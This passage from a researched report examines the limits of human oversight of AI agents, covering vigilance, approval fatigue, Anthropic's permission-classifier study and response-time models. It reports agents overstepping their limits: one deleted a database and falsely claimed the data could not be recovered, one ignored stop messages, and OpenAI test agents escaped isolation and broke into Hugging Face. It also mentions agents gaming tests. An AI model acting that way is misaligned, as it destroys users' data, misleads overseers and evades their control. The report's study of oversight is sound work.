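|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
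| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and averages in the paper. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people no longer rejected any right answers. They caught no more errors than before and were more confident about the ones they missed. With 12 people, the true effect on confidence could be anything from almost nothing to very large.

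The researchers made the checklists by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The researchers suspect these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Checking a result instead of understanding the cause

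All this seems to support the premise that overseers understand complex systems less well, but they often don't need to understand how a system works to check its output or undo its mistakes. A clerk can compare a refund with the price of the order in a few seconds, whether a fixed rule or five agents produced it. She can check that a payment is below €200 without knowing anything about language models. If an agent reformats a document badly, its user can restore the old version without finding out what went wrong. In such cases complexity matters little, provided the overseer is paying attention and has time to act.

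Other results take a lot of work to check. Anyone can confirm that each recipe in the agent's list of tuna appetisers contains tuna, but to confirm that none is missing, they have to search the site themselves. A search for relevant court cases, or a claim that a program has no security faults, is hard to check for the same reason. One person in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said that she could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Many participants redid the task in a browser.

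A simple calculation shows when this defeats the purpose of the agent. Let W be the time a person needs to do the task herself, I the time she needs to instruct the agent and V the time she needs to check its result. Suppose she rejects a share q of the results and does those tasks herself. On average, the agent saves her time only if I + V + qW is less than W, which means that:

V < (1 − q)W − I

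If a task would take a user 30 minutes to do herself and three minutes to explain to an agent, and she rejects one result in five, delegating saves time only if each check takes less than 21 minutes. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, she would be quicker without the agent. In practice, she will probably keep using the agent and check less.

An agent can also do harm while producing a correct result. It might write working code but delete a colleague's files in the process, or pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the test. An overseer who looks only at the result would miss both. A correct result is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a different task. A manager who cannot predict an agent's actions can still restrict them, for example by denying it permission to delete anything.

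The premise is therefore strongest when an overseer has to know the cause of a fault or cannot check the result without redoing the work. Deployers can make these cases somewhat less common by requiring an agent to quote its evidence beside each claim and to list what it assumed or failed to find. They can also divide the work into small pieces that people can test separately, as many of the programmers did. But each piece can pass its test while the whole is wrong. For example, each of the three €200 payments was within the limit, so someone had to add them up to see the problem.

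## Why people approve too readily, and how many systems one person can watch

An overseer who can recognise a fault may still miss it because she has stopped looking closely. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes this more likely. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Watching is tiring, and the operator no longer practises the work. When the machine fails, she has to do the hardest part of a job she now rarely does. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the training an operator needs.

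Her argument covers both a loss of attention, which can begin within an hour, and a loss of skill, which would take months or years. Psychologists have studied the loss of attention since the 1940s.

### Long watches

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his laboratory test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

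Their performance had clearly declined after the first half hour, according to a review of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), *The vigilance decrement*. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, people watched the same kind of dial and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over time they missed more double steps and responded to the light more slowly, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both problems.

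Psychologists disagree about why tired observers miss more signals. They may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may want more evidence before reporting one. In an experiment from the 1960s, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger. Over time they reported fewer real targets but also raised fewer false alarms, and their ability to tell the difference did not change. Other experiments did find a loss of ability. Klein and Feltmate add that some observers may simply have looked away or started daydreaming, which is hard to distinguish from the other explanations in the data. A deployer would need to know the cause to choose a remedy. Making it easier to refuse may help a clerk who hesitates to reject doubtful refund requests, but not one who has stopped reading them.

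These experiments mostly used brief signals that disappeared if nobody noticed them. A supervisor who watches a running list of refunds is like the radar operator. A clerk in the loop is more like an airport baggage screener, because requests wait for her decision.

### Rare problems

Baggage screeners and radiologists can look at an image for as long as they like, but the images almost never contain what they are looking for. In North America, screening finds about three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. This rarity makes people miss a larger share of the targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with artificial baggage images in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

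Across a wide range of tasks, making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Their meta-analysis covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

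Most studies find that people can still tell targets from non-targets but demand more evidence before they report one. This can be reasonable. Suppose that a share p of requests is harmful, that approving a harmful one costs M, and that refusing a harmless one costs R. The overseer notices something odd that is k times as likely in a harmful request as in a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice on average when p × k × M is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means that:

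k > (1 − p)R/(pM)

If half of all requests are harmful, and approving a harmful request is as bad as refusing a harmless one, she should refuse whenever k is above 1. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, k has to be above 999. But if approving a harmful request is also 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold falls back to about 1. So an overseer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible will approve almost everything, even though her employer may have hired her to prevent the few mistakes that do serious harm.

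Feedback seems to strengthen the reluctance to report rare targets. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, people became more reluctant only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues explain that people learn to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. An overseer probably learns the same thing each time she approves a request and nothing bad happens. In a mammography task, feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them report too many rather than too few.

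In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts.

Whatever the cause, the effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one remedy increased the detection of rare targets: short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms.

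### Automation bias

An overseer who reviews a system's recommendation already has an answer in front of her. Automation bias can lead her to follow a wrong recommendation without checking it, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both kinds of mistake. They erred around 55% of the time when they could have found the fault by checking information they already had.

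That figure shows that expertise and available evidence are not enough to prevent mistakes, but the article doesn't report how often pilots made the same mistakes without the automation. Some of the radiologists who followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues might also have made the same mistakes alone. To measure the bias itself, researchers have to give the same cases to people with and without the system's advice.

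Accepting the advice can also be sensible, because it can make a person right more often. Suppose a clerk decides 95% of refunds correctly on her own and the refund tool decides 99% correctly. Over 1,000 refunds, she would make 50 mistakes if she always followed her own judgement and ten if she always accepted the tool's. Always accepting is better, but she then catches none of the tool's ten mistakes. To improve on the tool, she has to know which of its decisions to doubt, and she gets less practice at this as its mistakes become rarer.

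One remedy is to have the overseer record her own decision before she sees the system's, so that the recommendation can't influence her first judgement. She then has to do most of the work herself, so the method suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones. Users may also resist it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce their overreliance.

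### Anthropic's test of approval requests

Approval requests from AI agents combine these difficulties because they are frequent, rarely harmful, and usually interrupt someone who wants to finish a task. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of the requests.

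In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests for many of its customers with a classifier, here an AI model that examines an action and decides whether to block it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97% and an experiment comparing the classifier with human reviewers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to justify the change, so it had an interest in the classifier doing well.

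An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

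The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
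| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, having a person review whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too. A person who saw only a few selected requests might be more careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

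The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous command's position, and testers who reached 50 requests may have been working faster from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the poor result, because the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Regular breaks would at best bring them back to that level.

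Programmers might do better or worse than the testers in their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic does not describe their programming experience, so some may not have understood what the command would do. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and each saw a dangerous command within one session. Dangerous commands are probably rarer in real work, and people tend to miss rare things more often.

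The classifier's 89% comes from a comparison that did not include harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed a far larger share of dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

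Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own settings. Some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

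By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some organisations were therefore probably wrong to believe that a person was approving every action.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users click without reading. Its experiment supports this, but the approval rate alone is very weak evidence. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%.

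In general, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless requests that she refuses. Her approval rate is:

1 − pc − (1 − p)f

When p is 0.001, refusing harmful requests can lower her approval rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however careful she is. Nearly all the variation in approval rates comes from harmless requests that she refuses, perhaps because she wanted the task done differently.

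| Reviewer | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Catches all harm but is fussy | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one is useless and the other catches everything. Setting a target for refusals would probably make reviewers fussier without making them more careful.

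Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Users do seem to think harder about plans, but the comparison exaggerates the difference in care, because a user who prefers another solution can reject a safe plan. It still suggests that people may give more thought to a few decisions about the whole task than to a long series of single commands, so a deployer could ask users to approve the plan and a few risky steps.

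Measuring how many harmful requests a reviewer catches requires knowing which requests are harmful. Anthropic knew because it had planted them. In ordinary use, if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 100 a day would see a harmful one about every ten working days, or about 22 a year. If she caught 13.6% of them, she would catch about three and approve about 19. Her approval rate would be almost the same as that of a colleague who caught all 22.

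### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving single actions have not necessarily stopped overseeing the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

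Anthropic thinks that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead emphasised that these users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, since the rate of interruption nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without an interruption.

The comparison also makes new users look more passive than they are, because it counts only interruptions. If Claude asks before every action, a new user can refuse an action without interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions are also not typical of those who start. They may be better programmers or work on longer tasks with more chances to interrupt.

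Interruptions also don't measure how much harm was prevented. People most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but the study did not count how many.

Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. This fits the premise that more autonomy leaves an overseer less time for each action. The gap also means that averages across all tasks overstate how much people oversee the complex ones.

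Experienced users may lose little by giving up approvals they would have clicked through anyway. Their gain depends on whether they are watching when something goes wrong, and a person who runs several agents at once can't watch them all.

### How many agents one person can run

Researchers who study how people supervise robots call the number of robots that one person can handle the "fan-out". The same calculation works for AI agents. Let U be the time that an agent can work unattended and A the time that a person then spends checking its work and giving it new instructions. Each agent goes through a cycle that lasts U + A minutes and takes up A minutes of the person's time. If the person divides her whole time among the agents, the number she can run is:

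(U + A)/A = U/A + 1

If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, one person can run six. While she deals with one of them, the other five keep working.

Longer unattended runs don't automatically raise this number. If the agents improve and work for 60 minutes at a time, but each run then takes 12 minutes to review, she can still run only six. Her hour is still full, with five 12-minute checks instead of 15 four-minute ones. If the review still took four minutes, she could run 16. So she can run more agents only when unattended time grows faster than the time needed for a proper check. The better displays and quotable evidence discussed earlier could help by shortening the check.

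In Anthropic's February study, half of all Claude Code turns lasted about 45 seconds or less. If checking each turn also takes 45 seconds, one person can run only two such agents. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, nearly twice as long as in the previous autumn. A person who spent five minutes on each review could run ten agents that worked that long, but five minutes may not be enough to review 45 minutes of work.

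The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes the person switches between tasks instantly. If she needs another two minutes each time to remember what an agent was doing, each visit in the 20-minute example takes six minutes, and she can watch four agents instead of six.

It also assumes that the agents finish neatly one after another. If working and checking times instead vary at random around averages of 20 and four minutes (following exponential distributions), two agents will sometimes finish together, and at other times none will need checking. A standard queueing calculation shows that with six agents she would be busy about 81% of the time, and each agent would wait nearly six minutes on average before she began checking its work. On average, only about four of the six would be working at any moment. The delay costs money but is otherwise harmless if an agent stops and waits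 for approval, whereas an agent that carries on while she is busy may do damage that she sees too late.

Managers who want more output may assign more agents than the formula allows. The work doesn't visibly break down when they do, because people can always check faster. Rearranging the formula shows how much time each check can take if one person has to keep N agents running:

A = U/(N − 1)

A reviewer who needs four minutes for each check has only about 1.8 if she oversees 12 agents that each work for 20 minutes between checks. She can still review every agent, and the records will show an approval for each. Deployers should therefore measure how long a proper check takes before they decide how many agents to give one person, and measure it again when the agents' tasks change.

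### Whether oversight erodes the overseer's skill

Rest can restore attention, but not a skill lost through lack of practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that current ways of using agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires.

The argument, which starts from Bainbridge, is that when an agent does the work, its user has fewer chances to look for evidence, compare alternatives and find out why something failed. Experienced people get out of practice, and newcomers may never learn the work. Both then rely more on superficial signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation. The paper adds that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make overseers check even less.

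The early steps are plausible because most skills need practice. *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. Some people also use AI heavily. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, about half a normal working week.

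The paper's direct evidence is thinner. It is a position paper with no new data, and it relies partly on users' own accounts of how hard it is to stay engaged. The most concrete measurement it cites comes from a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent, and connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone can catch. Lower connectivity while using a tool also may not mean that someone has lost the ability to do the work alone.

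Some other findings do not show lost skill, though they can look as if they do. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, but this happened within a single session, too quickly for them to forget what a dangerous command looks like. The programmer in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues who approved code in an unfamiliar language had never learned that language well, so he had not lost a skill.

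Anthropic's February study suggests that experience might even help. Experienced users interrupt more often, and one possible reason given in the study is that they have sharper instincts for when to step in. People could well become worse at doing a task themselves but better at recognising a particular agent's typical mistakes. Recognising those mistakes would be useful until the agent changed or made a new kind of mistake. To find out which effect is larger, an employer could randomly assign some staff to work with an agent for six months and others to work without one, then ask both groups to find errors in the same set of the agent's results.

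Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough while agents keep improving. These are good reasons not to count on adaptation, but they don't show that skills are declining.

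How much any loss of skill matters also depends on how much skill the check requires. A clerk who compares a refund with the price of the order will not forget how to compare them. A radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan needs nearly the same skill as one who reads it alone, so her employer has more reason to worry about her losing that skill.

Where the skill matters, regular practice is a precaution that sacrifices fairly little output. The paper recommends that users sometimes do the underlying task without AI, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. If an agent lets a programmer do 50% more work, spending one day in ten without it would reduce her output by only about 3%. The loss is much greater for an employer that has already cut its staff to the number needed to supervise the agents, because nobody has a day to spare.

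## Whether a person can intervene before harm is done

An alert and skilled overseer who is on the loop can still be too slow. She can prevent harm only if her response time is shorter than the time available. Her response time is the time she needs to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus the time her action takes to have effect. The time available runs from the first visible sign of the problem until nobody can prevent the harm any more. The condition is therefore:

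notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time available

### A worked example

Suppose an agent that is tidying a customer database starts deleting 20 records a second from a table of 1,200. The table is empty after 60 seconds. The overseer needs 45 seconds to notice, 90 to understand what is happening, and 15 to decide to stop the agent and do so. Her response takes 150 seconds, so she stops the agent 90 seconds after the last record is deleted.

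Suppose an AI agent is deleting 1,200 records at 20 per second. An employee who stops it after T seconds, where T is less than 60, saves 1,200 − 20T records. If her employer gave her an alarm that cut the time she takes to notice the problem to five seconds, she would still need 110 seconds to stop the agent and would save nothing. If her employer instead let her stop the agent on suspicion, before she understood the problem, she would need 60 seconds and would still save nothing. With both changes, she would need only 20 seconds and would save 800 records. An employer that tried either change alone would see no benefit and might wrongly give up on both.

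A person overseeing several agents may also be busy with another one. In the earlier queueing example, a finished agent waited nearly six minutes on average for the overseer's attention, about six times as long as this agent needs to empty the table.

The time available to intervene also depends on the harm in question. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, it has up to 30 days to prevent permanent data loss, although customers may have no service in the meantime.

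### Response times vary

The overseer will not take exactly the same time on every occasion. A common model for this is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve. Most responses are fairly quick, but a few take several times as long. If the median response time is m and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the share of responses that finish within t seconds is:

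Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose the median is 60 seconds and σ is 0.8. For t = 30, ln(30/60) is −0.69, dividing by 0.8 gives −0.87, and Φ(−0.87) is about 19%. The table compares this spread with a much narrower one.

| Time available | Responses in time, σ = 0.8 | Responses in time, σ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 19% | 1% |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 50% |
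| 120 seconds | 81% | 99% |
| 180 seconds | 92% | Over 99.9% |

With the wider spread, the average response takes 83 seconds, because a few very slow responses pull the average above the median. If a deployer designed its tool to give people 83 seconds to intervene, about a third of responses would still be too late. To catch 95% of problems in time, the tool would have to allow about 224 seconds, nearly four times the median.

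Variation in response times can also improve the expected outcome. In the deletion example, an overseer who always took 60 seconds to respond would save no records. If 60 seconds is instead the median, half of the responses are faster, and the overseer saves about 250 of the 1,200 records on average.

The 0.8 is an assumption. *InSight-R* (2025), a proposal for finding risky steps in operators' work, takes the 0.28 from IDHEAS-ECA, an established method for estimating how often nuclear operators fail. That figure applies to control-room tasks, where trained staff follow procedures they have practised. An office worker's response time will probably be less predictable when their agent does something unfamiliar, so a deployer that used the nuclear figure would underestimate how often responses are slow.

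### The 30-minute rule in nuclear power

Before nuclear engineers rely on an operator to do a task, they compare the time it requires with the time available. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for its inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says engineers should work out the time available by modelling the fault and the plant's response. They can find the time required by analysing the task, simulating it or watching people do it.

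If a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the safety system to start automatically and to need no human help during that period. Operators may start a safety system themselves, but they should not be able to cancel a correct automatic action.

The half-hour rule allows for the time staff need to diagnose a fault in a complicated reactor, where several faults can look alike. ONR accepts that the period may be of limited value for simpler facilities, but their operators must justify departing from it. International guidance that ONR cites suggests a minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for those elsewhere in the plant. European regulators allow earlier human action if the operator can justify it and staff regularly practise it in a full simulator.

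Regulators also differ on when the 30 minutes begin. ONR counts from when the operator is made aware of the problem, while the European regulators count from the event that caused it. If a fault stays hidden for 20 minutes, the European rule guarantees the operator only ten minutes after the first sign, while ONR's rule guarantees all 30.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up this question in 1978, when existing plants relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. The commission's *Item B-17* describes an effort to set a time criterion for such actions and to determine whether plants had to automate them.

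The 30-minute figure cannot simply be applied to AI, because the time people need to respond depends on the task. A clerk may recognise a wrong refund in a few seconds, while a security team may need days to understand what a group of agents has done. A deployer can still use the same method by working out how fast its tool could do serious harm with its present permissions, measuring how long its staff take to respond, and relying on them only when they can respond comfortably before that harm could happen.

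When people respond too late, the system may have acted too fast for anyone to stop. They may also have misunderstood what they saw, lacked the authority or means to intervene, or had no warning. One way to check whether speed was the main cause is to imagine giving the same people twice as much time. If they would probably still have failed, the main cause was something else.

### Drivers taking over from automation

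Researchers have measured human response times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then prompt the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's prompt and the driver's first conscious action, usually steering or braking.

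One earlier analysis in the review covered 520 takeover cases. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Another analysis covered 1,143 cases from four manufacturers and found an average of 1.14 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they have been busy with a demanding task. Some drivers take far longer than average, so Liang and colleagues warn against designing cars around the average.

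Warning a driver earlier helps only up to a point. If a car signals the driver to take over very early, the driver may see nothing wrong, take the signal for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer.

Some cars warn their drivers far too late. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, one car warned its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before. These warnings were practically useless, because a driver who waited for them would need to respond about five times as fast as the average response time of 2.72 seconds. A driver who was watching the road might have seen the car drift earlier and had time to intervene.

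These takeover times start with a request, so they leave out the time a driver needs to notice a problem without one. Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues tested that harder task in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). On a test track, 106 people drove with highly reliable automation that they were supposed to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a bag. Of the 76 drivers who had received reminders or explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle.

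These drivers saw the obstacle, but Victor and colleagues conclude that they had not understood that they needed to act, presumably because they expected the car to handle it. They may instead have expected the researchers to keep them safe on a test track, and some might have braked sooner on a public road. Either way, the delay came between seeing and acting, so a camera that checks whether someone is looking at the road would not detect it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the experiment as an example of people trusting machines despite warnings, and treats the speed of AI as a separate problem.

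### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

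| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification and fails to predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency but, by design, holds back its response for one second | Still looking down |
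| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

No driver could have used the alert, because the car covered less than four metres in the remaining 0.2 seconds. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after a different alert. If the car had warned her when it first detected the pedestrian, a similar response would have left her about 2.6 seconds to brake or swerve. However, a car that sounded an alarm for every object it could not classify would probably give so many false alarms that its operator would start to ignore them.

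The operator could have watched the road herself instead of relying on the car. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

The operator's inattention and the missing warning mattered more than speed. Uber had designed its driving system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to do so. Its engineers had also set the car's built-in collision warning and automatic brakes to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated the crash and estimated that its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That is slightly less than the average takeover time in the 520 cases,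 so even with the warning, many drivers who were looking away would have reacted too late.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. People there saw the problem almost immediately, but the company still lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

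According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The first visible sign was 97 e-mails mentioning a related error, which an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 a.m. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. An hour and a half was probably long enough to check eight servers, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

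When the market opened, senior staff saw a large number of shares building up in one of Knight's accounts. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm when the account exceeded it, and its reports became inaccurate under the heavy volume. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from.

The technology team then tried to find the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same fault on those servers. Under international nuclear guidance, designers should consider whether an operator might make an accident worse in this way. The risk is greatest when somebody has to repair a system they do not yet understand. Stopping the trading system before trying to repair it would have been safer.

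Knight's software was making nearly 1,500 trades a second, too fast for anyone to check each one, but staff didn't need to do that to disconnect the system. If losses had built up at a steady rate, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million, though this is only a rough estimate because the actual losses depended on share prices. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

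If Knight Capital's staff had had twice as long, they might have found the fault, but the system would have kept trading for another 45 minutes. They mainly lacked a working alarm and an instruction to stop trading first and investigate later. The system traded so fast that these gaps were extremely expensive.

### Agents that deleted data

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts a 2025 incident from press reports. An investor was building a prototype with an AI coding agent from the software company Replit and had written his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and created 4,000 fake records. When he asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly said he could not.

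The deletion went ahead mainly because the agent had permission to delete the records, with only a written instruction against it. The deletion may have been too fast to interrupt, but an approval step would have given the investor as long as he wanted to review it. The loss was reversible, but if he had believed the false reply and given up, he could have missed his chance to restore the records.

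In another case, a researcher at Meta let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. According to Huang, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began to delete messages in bulk. She noticed and sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept deleting until she terminated the program manually.

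The researcher completed every step that depends on the overseer, but her messages telling the agent to stop had no effect. A model processes a stop message as text and may not follow it, whereas terminating the program works either way. The cause was an inadequate means of stopping the agent, since twice as much time would not have helped her if she had spent it sending more messages. Deployers should therefore measure the time until a tool stops, not the time until someone asks it to.

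Huang's broader explanation for these failures is that people authorise a whole task, such as building a database, while the agent carries it out one command at a time. As with the three €200 payments, each command can look acceptable on its own, so reviewing commands more quickly may not help. Huang's explanation fits both cases better than another claim Huang quotes, that human review cannot stop failures at machine speed. In one case no one reviewed the deletion beforehand, and in the other the overseer intervened during the deletion but used a method that didn't work.

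### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how long the warning signs had been visible.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
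|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Exchanged messages through a shared software service and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service | After another alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline |
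| 7–8 July | Found a new way to exchange messages and reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
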